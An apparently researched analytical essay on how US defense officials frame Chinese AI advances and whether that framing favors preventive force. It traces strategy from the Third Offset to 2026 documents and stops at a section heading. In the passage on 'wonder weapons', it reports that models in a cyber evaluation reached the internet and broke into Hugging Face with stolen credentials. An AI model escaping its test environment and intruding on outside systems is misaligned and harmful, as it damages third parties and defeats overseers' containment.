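# How the US Defense Establishment Describes a Chinese AI Breakthrough, and Whether That Favors Force

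## Who speaks for the US defense establishment, and what would count as a Chinese AI breakthrough?

The US defense establishment is a loose group made up of the Pentagon's civilian leaders, the armed services and their chiefs, and the research institutes that advise them. Since 2014 its members have described China's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as a military danger in strategy documents, testimony to Congress and exercises that rehearse future crises. Their descriptions matter because officials usually consider only the responses that fit the problem as it has been described to them. Those responses could include more spending, export controls, talks with Beijing, sabotage or, at the extreme, an attack. Political scientists call this kind of description "framing", which means choosing what to compare an event with, what to present as at stake and which responses should follow.

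No one person speaks for the whole US defense establishment, and its members differ greatly in authority. The president would decide whether to use force against China. Under him, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, runs the Department of Defense, which has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Hegseth's orders bind the whole department, and his under secretaries turn them into programs. In January 2026, Hegseth made Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, the chief technology officer as well, and put Cameron Stanley in charge of data and AI. The Department of War's *This Week in DOW* (2026) reported both appointments. It also reported an announcement by the press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, that the department had dismantled advisory boards that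 she said "stifled innovation". That presumably leaves outside experts fewer formal ways to object.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, under their chairman, General Dan Caine, advise the president and the Secretary but command no forces. Each service chief raises, trains and equips one service, and so has a budget to defend. Fighting falls to the eleven combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a function; Indo-Pacific Command would fight a war with China. Hegseth announced plans for a twelfth, an Autonomous Warfare Command, in a September 2026 speech, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). Each service will add its own component, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Once the command exists, its officers will have a lasting reason to advocate for autonomous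 weapons. Officers and civilians also disagree with each other. Military leaders reportedly pushed back while the administration was drafting its 2026 defense strategy, according to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

RAND, a nonprofit, is one of the two institutes that matter most on Chinese AI. It runs three research centers for the Pentagon: one for the Army, one for the Air Force, and one for the Secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy and the Marine Corps. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report $426 million from contracts and grants in the fiscal year ending September 2025, with federal agencies supplying 92 percent of the US portion. Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a trade ranking of federal contractors, lists $263 million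 for RAND, of which $171 million is for defense.

The Pentagon does not necessarily pay for everything RAND publishes on China and AI. Much of that work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), an account of one of RAND's AGI exercises, lists its funding as RAND's operating income and gifts. The donors include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the investor Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have paid for research on catastrophic risk from AI.

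The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also in Washington, has a similar mix of donors. Those giving $500,000 or more in the year to September 2023 included the arms maker Northrop Grumman, Open Philanthropy and an Air Force office; Lockheed Martin, Microsoft and Meta each gave between $100,000 and $250,000. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control and takes no institutional positions, so its reports represent only their writers' views. Critics have grounds to question such funding. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of an institute that argues for military restraint, counted $7 million from Pentagon contractors to leading think tanks in 2024, a low estimate because about 40 percent of think tanks disclose no donors. But the donors' interests differ, since an arms maker stands to gain from a military contest with China, while a philanthropy worried about uncontrolled AI may prefer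 both countries to slow down. Such funding is a reason to check a think tank's arguments, though it doesn't show whether they are right.

### What each kind of text is for

The law requires the Secretary's office to issue a National Defense Strategy every four years, according to the United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy*. In the memorandum that opens the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), Hegseth ordered every part of the department to follow it. A shift in regional priorities could change where US forces are, which weapons the services buy and how alliances work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Defense Strategy* (2025). A public strategy sets priorities but is not a war plan, so if it leaves out preventive attack, that reveals little about what classified plans contain.

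In a threat assessment, intelligence agencies describe the rival and leave policy to others. In the March 2026 assessment, they ranked China as "the most capable competitor" in AI and said Beijing aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Analysts are blamed more for missing a danger than for warning of one that never arrives, so they have some reason to lean toward warning.

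Budget testimony is more openly meant to persuade. Congress sets defense policy and authorizes most defense spending through a yearly act, and the Secretary, the service chiefs and the commanders defend their budget requests before its committees. An admiral who describes Chinese AI at these hearings is usually also making the case for a program. Outside experts testify too, but they have no budget to protect and no authority. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a Senate cybersecurity subcommittee, RAND vice president Mitre (2025) urged the government to plan for several contingencies, including one in which "the Chinese get ahead".

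Officials are free to ignore the arguments and recommendations in think-tank reports, and readers can easily read too much into a recommendation. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) proposes a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to block a Chinese AGI project. This is not a recommendation to intervene, and the same list of proposals includes diplomatic channels with China. Articles in military journals carry even less weight. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published in a Marine Corps University journal, calls AGI the "ultimate asymmetric weapon". Although the journal is an official outlet, the view is the contributor's and does not bind any commander.

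Exercise reports come closest to showing how officials might choose, but they are also the easiest to overinterpret. In a tabletop exercise, people play officials and decide how to respond to an invented crisis. RAND's Day After AGI series runs two-hour exercises with ten to 16 players. In the runs that Smith and colleagues describe, players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator acted as national security advisor. The players heard intelligence reports, debated options and recommended a course of action, then did the same again after the scenario advanced. The researchers used notes from the discussions to identify the questions players kept asking and the capabilities and plans they wished they had. With only four runs, Smith and colleagues leave judgments about the best policy to later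 work. The players also didn't face a real Chinese response or bear responsibility for a real war.

### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

Speakers use "breakthrough", or words like it, for at least three different events.

The mildest kind of breakthrough would be a Chinese model that matches the best American ones. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model, it acknowledged that it trailed the leading US systems by roughly three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief. A successor that closed the gap would be a commercial and symbolic success, but it would not immediately give Chinese commanders a new weapon, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Outsiders could test the model if the company released it, though China also keeps some models private.

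A breakthrough could also be a sudden military capability, which Mitre calls a "wonder weapon". His example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in enemy cyber defenses that it allows "a splendid first cyber strike". Cold War planners used "splendid first strike" for a nuclear attack that left the enemy unable to hit back. Such a capability could emerge inside one laboratory and stay secret until its owner used it. Mitre ties it to AGI, but AI systems short of AGI already do damage through cyberattacks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. The intrusion was serious but fell far short of disarming a state.

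The arrival of AGI is the largest of the three events and the hardest to recognize. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise, Two Moonshots, in which US intelligence tells the players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. China has built nothing yet. The players must judge whether the timetable is credible, and later whether an American company that claims to have AGI really does. A "Chinese AGI breakthrough" may therefore be a decision, a claim or a working system. Researchers at CNAS add that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, and that its owner would still have to convert it into wealth and power, and might fail.

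These differences affect the case for using force. A government has no deadline for acting if Chinese models only match US ones. It does have one if it fears a disabling cyberattack, and it may have one if it fears a permanent Chinese lead. A strong Chinese chatbot alone does not prove either danger.

### Deterrence, coercion and two kinds of attack

Suppose US intelligence finds a data center in western China where engineers are training a model to break into military networks and expect to finish in a year.

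Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening to punish it or to make it fail. Washington could leave the data center in operation, warn Beijing that it would retaliate for any attack that used the model, and harden its own networks so that such an attack would achieve little.

Coercion is pressure meant to slow a rival down or make it change course. The United States could cut off China's chip supply or secretly corrupt the training run, and warn Beijing that worse will follow unless the project stops. Sabotage of this sort counts as coercion, but it is hard to distinguish from a military attack, because damage to a building looks much the same whether an agent or a missile caused it.

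A preventive attack is force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. For example, American aircraft might bomb a Chinese data center in the sixth month of training an AI model. China would have no finished model and would have ordered no attack, but Washington would rather fight now than after the balance of power had shifted.

In a preemptive attack, the attacker believes that the rival is about to strike. In this case, the model is complete, and intercepted orders suggest that Chinese operators will use it to attack US networks the next morning. American aircraft bomb the same data center that night.

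The last two cases involve the same target and the same bombs, but they differ in the attacker's belief about when the enemy will strike, and their legality depends on that belief. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defense but usually not a preventive one, according to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force. The study classes Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as preemptive, and Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preventive. Official usage is looser. The George W. Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy applied the word "preemptive" to strikes on threats that were not yet imminent, so a reader has to look at the threat a speaker describes as well as the label.

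### Five assumptions to test

Five assumptions, taken together, could lead from alarm about Chinese AI to an argument for force. No official document presents them as a list. They serve here as claims to look for in the texts, and a speaker may hold some of them and reject the rest.

1. AI competition is a race with a winner. Hegseth promised in January 2026 that "We will win this race", as quoted in Lokmat Times' *Must ensure America's military AI dominance so no adversary can exploit* (2026). A race has a finish line. In a contest where both sides keep improving, a country that falls behind can still catch up.

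2. Being first is decisive. Mitre told the Senate that AGI "might" bring a significant first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit of reaching a technology before one's rivals. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see a danger in the expectation itself, because it could drive an all-out race that leaves the United States less secure. Mueller was also a co-author of *Striking First*.

3. The rival's abilities and aims should be read at their worst. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave a speech that presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. In CSIS's commentary this becomes a declaration of intent to dominate the United States. That may be correct, but a wish to lead and a wish to dominate are different aims, and they call for different answers.

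4. Delay is more dangerous than error. Hegseth has put barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing among the department's "operational risks", according to the Department of War. He was talking about how fast the Pentagon adopts software. Whether officials reason the same way about the use of force needs separate evidence.

5. War with the rival is likely anyway. Hegseth's talk of adversaries "running a wartime arms race" describes a pace of work and does not amount to a forecast of war. Yet the case for preventive attack depends heavily on this assumption. The authors of *Striking First* trace such attacks to a belief that an enemy attack is, or may be, inevitable otherwise. An official who accepts the other four assumptions but expects no war has a reason to hurry, and much less reason to strike.

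## How did AI become central to US military strategy against China?

US defense planners first considered using AI against China as a possible way to counter the threat from guided missiles. By 2014, China and Russia were building enough accurate guided weapons to threaten the American bases, ships and aircraft needed to defend an ally. In 2026, the Secretary of War describes military AI itself as a race. Over that period, officials writing about AI wrote less about deterring China and more about staying ahead, while those writing general defense strategy kept deterrence as their stated aim.

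### The Third Offset

On November 15, 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a "defense innovation initiative" in a speech at the Reagan Presidential Library in California. He cited the rise of Russia and China, according to Nextgov's *Hagel outlines DOD 'innovation initiative'* (2014). In a memorandum quoted in AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014), he ordered more wargaming, new ideas for how forces should fight, and a research program to find breakthrough technologies. He wanted robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing such as 3D printing. His list did not include AI by name, though autonomous systems and big data analysis both draw on it.

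Pentagon officials called the effort the Third Offset. An offset strategy is a US plan to use superior technology to make up for a rival's advantage in numbers or geography. Hagel put his deputy, Robert Work, in charge. Work had run the think tank CNAS, where he helped write a study of "War in the Robotic Age", according to Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014). The program was therefore partly a think-tank idea that one of its advocates brought into government.

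In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) explained the reasoning to a CNAS audience with Cold War history. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union had more troops than NATO, stationed close to the inner German border. The United States offset that advantage with battlefield nuclear weapons, some small enough to give to battalion commanders. By the 1970s, the Soviet Union had matched the American long-range nuclear arsenal, so a threat to answer a tank attack with nuclear weapons was no longer believable. In 1973, the Pentagon began studying alternatives, and its leaders chose conventional weapons that almost never missed. After an American demonstration in 1977, the head of the Soviet General Staff came to believe that such weapons could stop a Soviet offensive as well as tactical nuclear weapons.

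Work said this helped end the Cold War, but he was promoting a successor program, and the Soviet collapse had many other causes. He also made a narrower point, that Soviet commanders changed their expectations before anyone had used the new weapons against them. This point is more useful to his argument because deterrence depends on what the rival believes.

By 2015 the US was losing its advantage in precision weapons. In a war, its forces would have to cross an ocean, break into a region under missile fire as dense and accurate as their own, and fight an enemy with equally advanced weapons, all under cyber and electronic attack. Work thought AI could help, but his evidence was thin. He cited a study by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, whose members believed AI had reached an inflection point, "even though we are unable to scientifically prove it". He also cited a Bank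 of America Merrill Lynch report that advised companies to adopt AI early or lose competitiveness, and said the advice "applies directly to the military competition". That advice is a weak guide for armies, because they don't compete for customers every day and one that adopts an unreliable system early may do worse than one that waits.

Work described five building blocks:

- **Learning machines** would spot warning signs in masses of data, or respond where people are too slow. Israel's Iron Dome missile defense already worked out which incoming rockets would land on empty ground and ignored them.
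- **Human-machine collaboration** would help people to make decisions. In 2005 two amateur chess players with three computers beat a field of grandmasters and machines.
- **Assisted human operations** would give soldiers wearable electronics, heads-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons.
- **Human-machine combat teaming** would pair crewed and uncrewed vehicles, as the Army already did with Apache helicopters and Gray Eagle drones.
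- **Network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons** would keep working under cyberattack or without GPS.

A learning network would connect all five. Suppose a ship fires seven missiles at an enemy group, and one flies high to observe the enemy's defenses. It sends data on an unfamiliar defense to a learning machine, which suggests a response. The human commander approves a change to the software, and the next seven missiles use it. Work believed that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, though he made an exception for machines that defend against attacks too fast for people to handle.

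The strategy's stated purpose was to prevent a war. "This is all about deterrence", Work said, and he meant deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that an attack would fail. Earlier that year, in London, he had described the strategy as a way to bolster what the Department of Defense (2015) called "a weakened conventional deterrence". He also wanted military cooperation with China and confidence-building measures "to make sure that we never come to blows".

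Yet forces built for denial are also good at winning, as Work noted, and a Chinese planner can't easily tell which purpose they serve. Work planned to reveal some capabilities to deter competitors and conceal others for use in war, so that competitors would "wonder what's behind the black curtain". That uncertainty may make Beijing cautious, but it also gives Beijing a reason to assume the worst. American planners made a milder version of the same assumption. Work said the defense program focused on "potential adversary capabilities, not necessarily intentions". This was a routine planning method and didn't reflect any special alarm about AI.

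Work did not think being first would settle the contest. In the 1970s the Pentagon knew the Soviet Union couldn't copy its information technology, but AI was different because companies were developing it and would sell it to everyone. He compared the situation to the years between the world wars, when several countries had radios, aircraft and tanks, and the advantage went to whoever combined them best. "So we shouldn't count on a lasting advantage", he said. Minutes later he asked Congress for support so that the United States could "maintain a lasting advantage". The two remarks are consistent only if the advantage has to be renewed constantly, which is a much stronger reason to keep spending than to stop a rival by force before some final deadline.

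### Project Maven and the turn to great-power competition

In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven, the Pentagon's first prominent AI program, to go through video from surveillance drones using machine learning. It was meant to help analysts in the campaign against the Islamic State, who had far more footage than they could watch, and had little to do with fighting China. But Work's founding memorandum also argued that the department had to move faster on AI to keep its advantage over capable competitors. Maven now detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

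In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Maven. Work had warned that commercial firms were leading in AI, and now it was clear that some of them might refuse to work with the military. Officials feared this would help China, where they assumed companies had less freedom to refuse.

In January 2018 Jim Mattis, President Trump's first defense secretary, issued the first National Defense Strategy in ten years. It made competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's main concern, a priority that a speaker at Brookings (2018), a Washington think tank, summarized as "great power competition, not terrorism." Mattis called China a "strategic competitor" and a revisionist power, meaning one that wants to change the international order. He wrote that Beijing sought to dominate the Indo-Pacific in the near term and eventually to displace the United States as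 the leading global power.

In his strategy, Mattis listed AI with hypersonic weapons, robotics, directed energy and biotechnology among the technologies he expected to decide future wars. He promised to invest broadly in military uses of AI and autonomy, including commercial advances. But he also wrote that his most far-reaching objective with China was a military relationship of "transparency and non-aggression". He thus combined a harsh account of Chinese aims with an offer of a more stable relationship, and did not treat war as the expected outcome.

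The Pentagon's first AI strategy followed later in 2018, and officials released a public summary in February 2019. They warned that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode US advantages, and they proposed that the US military respond by adopting AI itself. A new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would spread AI tools across the services, working with companies, universities and allies. The Pentagon also promised to lead in military ethics and AI safety, and to share its safety practices with other countries. At this stage it presented safety as something that would help it adopt AI.

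### The commission, the "pacing challenge" and Replicator

The most forceful case for treating AI as the center of the rivalry came from outside the Pentagon, from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and Work was his deputy. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could overtake it as the world leader in AI within a decade.

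The commissioners went beyond the Third Offset by treating leadership in AI as a national goal in its own right, affecting the economy and political values as well as the armed forces, and by seeking to slow China down. They proposed keeping US chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's, partly by working with allies to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. Under this report's definition, that is coercion, though by economic means. They also set a goal for the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

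Although the commissioners believed the United States had to win the competition, they also recommended talks with Russia and China. They opposed a ban on AI-enabled weapons, partly because they doubted that the two countries would comply. But they wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and to discuss how AI could cause a crisis to escalate. In six years, Work had gone from warning that no advantage would last to helping lead a campaign to win the competition, although the two positions are compatible if winning means staying ahead.

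President Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, made China the "pacing challenge" in the 2022 National Defense Strategy, meaning the standard against which the Pentagon measures and builds its forces. The first Trump administration had already reached the same conclusion about China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’*. Unlike a race, a pacing challenge has no end point, but it ties American spending to Chinese progress, so every Chinese advance becomes a reason for the US to pursue its own.

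Austin gave AI a modest place. Where companies were driving progress, as in trusted AI and autonomy, he wanted the Pentagon to be a "fast follower" that adopted commercial products quickly. Although the document made China the measure of US military power, he also wrote in it that conflict with China was "neither inevitable nor desirable", directly rejecting the assumption that war is coming anyway. The Pentagon's second AI strategy, in November 2023, concentrated on data, software and gaining an advantage through better and faster decisions by commanders. It didn't single out AGI.

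The Replicator initiative connected these ideas to a possible war with China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. The earlier offset strategies had used better technology to counter larger numbers. Hicks also wanted large numbers of drones that commanders could accept losing.

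She presented the program as deterrence, meant to make Chinese leaders consider the risks of aggression each day and conclude that it was not the day to attack. This was again deterrence by denial, with cheap drones in place of Work's smarter missiles. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems, not thousands. The shortfall gave the Pentagon's next leaders evidence that the department's procedures were too slow.

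### "Speed wins": the AI memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth set out his AI strategy in a six-page memorandum to Department of War leaders, dated January 9, 2026. The strategy's goal is "Military AI Dominance" through an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that AI would redefine military affairs over the next decade and called this transformation "a race".

In the memorandum, Hegseth used the word "race" five times, once as part of "AI arms race", but named no rival country, only "adversaries" and "the enemy". China is the obvious candidate, given what officials had said since 2014, but he did not estimate Chinese capabilities or claim that China was about to overtake the United States. He described the race as "fueled by" innovation in the American private sector, and he believed that the United States was already ahead.

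Hegseth's memorandum requires the Pentagon to install new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, so the pace depends on when American companies launch products, not on what China does. Hegseth expected a race "for the foreseeable future", and he didn't make the usual argument for urgent action, that a rival will soon win for good. But the memorandum also sets no condition for slowing down, so its orders would remain in force even if Chinese progress stalled.

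Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single leader, with monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. Three are for combat. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network is meant to produce AI agents that help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and destroying it. Ender's Foundry is for simulations. Among the other four, GenAI.mil gives the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents automates office work.

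Of the two intelligence projects, Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant would move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memorandum mentions deterrence nowhere else, and Hegseth did not explain the phrase. The public wording could mean using AI to measure whether exercises and deployments change a rival's behavior. It could also mean applying pressure more actively, which would be closer to coercion. Some special initiatives are in a classified annex.

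Other orders remove obstacles. An official who denies the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to allow "any lawful use", so that a supplier's policies could not limit what the military does with a model. Google's departure from Maven had exposed the military's dependence on reluctant companies, and this clause addresses that problem.

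In his most important sentence on safety, Hegseth tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its designers or users intend, so he may have been telling the department to accept some risk of AI that behaves in unintended ways. But alignment can also mean agreement between offices in a large organization. Since the surrounding text is about adoption rates and learning speed, he may also have meant that the department shouldn't wait for everyone to agree.

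Either way, he offered no evidence for the comparison, and he did not distinguish between uses, so the same rule covers an unreliable model that drafts a travel form and one that recommends targets. He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and told them to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". The memorandum is the clearest official statement of the assumption that delay is more dangerous than error. It does not apply that assumption to a decision to attack, but the software will help commanders plan and choose targets, so a tolerance for error in procurement could affect the information that reaches a president in a crisis.

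In 2021 the Pentagon adopted six tenets for responsible AI, covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring, but by 2026 it had not fully put them into practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published an audit of its compliance in October 2026. Of 64 planned efforts, 29 remained incomplete in April 2026, and the responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office's coordinating council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

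The auditors also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, four said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 AI uses the department reported, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had at least begun to apply the tenets.

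The council stopped meeting a year before Hegseth signed his memorandum, so the memorandum did not cause all of these problems. But he signed it when the office responsible for catching errors was already weak, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. Military Times also quoted Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, who said that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". In his view, the memorandum presents a false choice, because a commander gains nothing from a faster system that fails in use.

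### "Strength, not confrontation"

Two weeks after the AI memorandum, Hegseth issued the 2026 National Defense Strategy, which has a very different tone. It ranks defending the homeland first and deterring China second. In it, the Department of War says it wants to prevent China from dominating the United States or its allies, but that its goal "is not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them". The department seeks a balance of power that Beijing could "accept and live under".

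To deter China by denial, US forces would build a strong defense along the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. The department also promises a wider range of contacts with the People's Liberation Army, China's military, to support strategic stability and keep incidents from escalating. This combination of deterrence and talks is much the same formula that Work gave in 2015.

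This strategy barely discusses AI and names it only once, as a technology for rebuilding the defense industry. It describes China's military buildup as fast, large and of high quality, but contains no warning about a Chinese AI breakthrough or instructions for responding to one.

The January memorandum uses the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" to introduce its rules against what Hegseth calls ideological tuning of models and against suppliers' limits on military use. The defense strategy, also from January, uses nearly the same words to support a limited aim toward China and a willingness to coexist with it. Hegseth could reconcile the two by saying that technological dominance is the means to a balance of power. Beijing may not accept that explanation. Within two weeks, the US said that it did not want to dominate China and that it would dominate military AI,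 and military planners usually prepare for the more threatening statement.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) emphasized the softer tone. Allport's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* (2026) compared the threat priorities in the 2018, 2022 and 2026 strategies and concluded that the main lines of US policy continued, with China and Taiwan still at the center. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* found notable differences in how the department discusses China, but a continuing emphasis on deterring it. The wording of the 2026 strategy supports the view that policy toward China has mostly continued. Its promise of a denial defense is as firm as earlier promises, and the biggest change is in how it describes China's aims,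 which Mattis and Austin had described in much darker terms.

Other parts of the strategy suggest more willingness to use force. The department says that US forces must always be able to conduct "devastating strikes" against targets anywhere in the world. It also celebrates Operation Midnight Hammer, the 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear program, as proof that the president follows through on his word. Iran had no nuclear weapon at the time, and the strategy does not claim that an Iranian attack was imminent, so the operation looks preventive even by the department's own account. It shows that the same leadership will use force to stop a rival from acquiring a technology. Unlike Iran, however, China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the strategy treats it differently by offering to negotiate.

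### Congress asks for a plan for AGI

Neither January document mentions AGI, but Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to plan for it. Section 1535 of the annual defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025, required the Secretary to set up a steering committee by April 1, 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the services.

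Congress told the committee to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and to draw up a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that now exist. The committee must also consider how humans could override such systems, assess what US adversaries are doing, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI, and develop ways to defend against hostile uses of it. The text again names no country, and Congress did not ask for plans to stop a rival's project.

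The idea for the committee began with a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025, whose heading put AGI in the committee's name (U.S. Congress, 2025). The final version uses the broader name "Artificial Intelligence Futures" and, as Lawfare points out, doesn't define AGI. The committee will have to choose a definition, which will affect how much its members worry about who reaches AGI first.

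The act also contains a check on rapid AI adoption. Section 1533 sets up a team under the Pentagon's AI chief that must assess major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). Hegseth's board can waive internal rules but not statutes, so it cannot remove this requirement as a blocker. However, the assessments may take two years, while new models must reach users within 30 days.

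The steering committee appears to have published nothing as of late October 2026, but its report to Congress is not due until January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must then make the unclassified part public. The committee's mandate ends in December 2027. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment that would give the Pentagon's AI office a standing duty to prepare for AGI. The Pentagon has published strategies for adopting AI quickly and for deterring China, but it has not yet said publicly what it would do if China reached AGI first.

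None of the documents in this history calls for an attack on Chinese AI, and only the commission's report makes denying technology to China a central demand.

| Document | Wording on China | Use of AI | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Offset, 2014–15 | A rising power and an "enduring strategic challenge" | Human-machine teams, learning networks | Deterrence through technological superiority; military talks |
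| Project Maven, 2017 | One of several competitors; the first task was counterterrorism | Analysis of drone video | Faster adoption, to keep superiority |
| National Defense Strategy, 2018 | "Strategic competitor", revisionist power | One of several decisive technologies | Superiority and deterrence; a relationship of non-aggression |
| First Pentagon AI strategy, 2018 | Its AI investment threatens US advantages | Tools across all the services | Superiority, with safety and ethics |
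| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Could overtake the US in AI within a decade | Central to national power | Superiority, denial of technology, talks on nuclear risks |
| National Defense Strategy, 2022 | "Pacing challenge"; conflict not inevitable | Quick adoption of commercial AI | Deterrence |
| Replicator, 2023 | Its main advantage is mass | Thousands of cheap autonomous systems | Deterrence by denial |
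| AI memorandum, January 2026 | Not named; only "adversaries" | Throughout the department, from offices to targeting | Superiority ("dominance") |
| National Defense Strategy, January 2026 | Very powerful, but a "decent peace" is possible | One mention, under industry | Deterrence by denial; military talks |
| Defense act, section 1535 | Not named; only "adversaries" | Planning for AGI | Forecasts, safeguards and defenses |

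## What do US officials and officers say China's military would gain from better AI?

American officials expect better AI to help China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), find US forces sooner, choose targets faster, fly more drones with fewer pilots and break into more networks. Most of these expectations predate ChatGPT and appear in *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a CNAS report that draws largely on Chinese military writings. The title refers to a point that some Chinese officers expect, when combat will move too fast for human minds to follow. The report predicted that the PLA would use AI in uncrewed vehicles, intelligence analysis, war games, information warfare and advice to commanders. Pentagon officials expect nearly the same uses today.

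Kania called China "a true peer" in AI that might overtake the United States. CNAS's *World power threatened by Chinese AI*, a press account of her report, also gave one expert's view that such accusations could be "sabre-rattling". Her fairly modest advice was that the US military should work on the non-technical parts of defense, so that it would be ready for a future without its usual technological advantage, according to Defense & Aerospace Report's *CNAS' 'Battlefield Singularity'* (2017). The Air Force's China institute gave its readers a summary of Kania's work.

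Eric Schmidt, who then headed a Pentagon advisory board, gave a similar warning at a CNAS conference that year. He said that in five years the two countries would "kind of be at the same level, possibly", the NZ Herald reported. China did close in, but more slowly than he predicted. In autumn 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, still put it six months to a year behind, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*.

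### The two official reports

Congress requires the Department of War to report on the Chinese military every year. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, published in December 2025, lists three military uses for large language models, the technology behind chatbots: writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions, and tailoring false or slanted content to its audience. It says Chinese companies and universities "narrowed the performance gap" in these models in 2024, a year before the report came out.

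Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to a Senate committee on March 18, 2026. The agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and noted that armed forces were already using it in combat, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment itself contains no request.

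Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official now at a security company, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to command systems and operational data. If he is right, a lead of a few months in developing models matters less than how well a military can integrate them into its weapons.

### From a better model to a military effect

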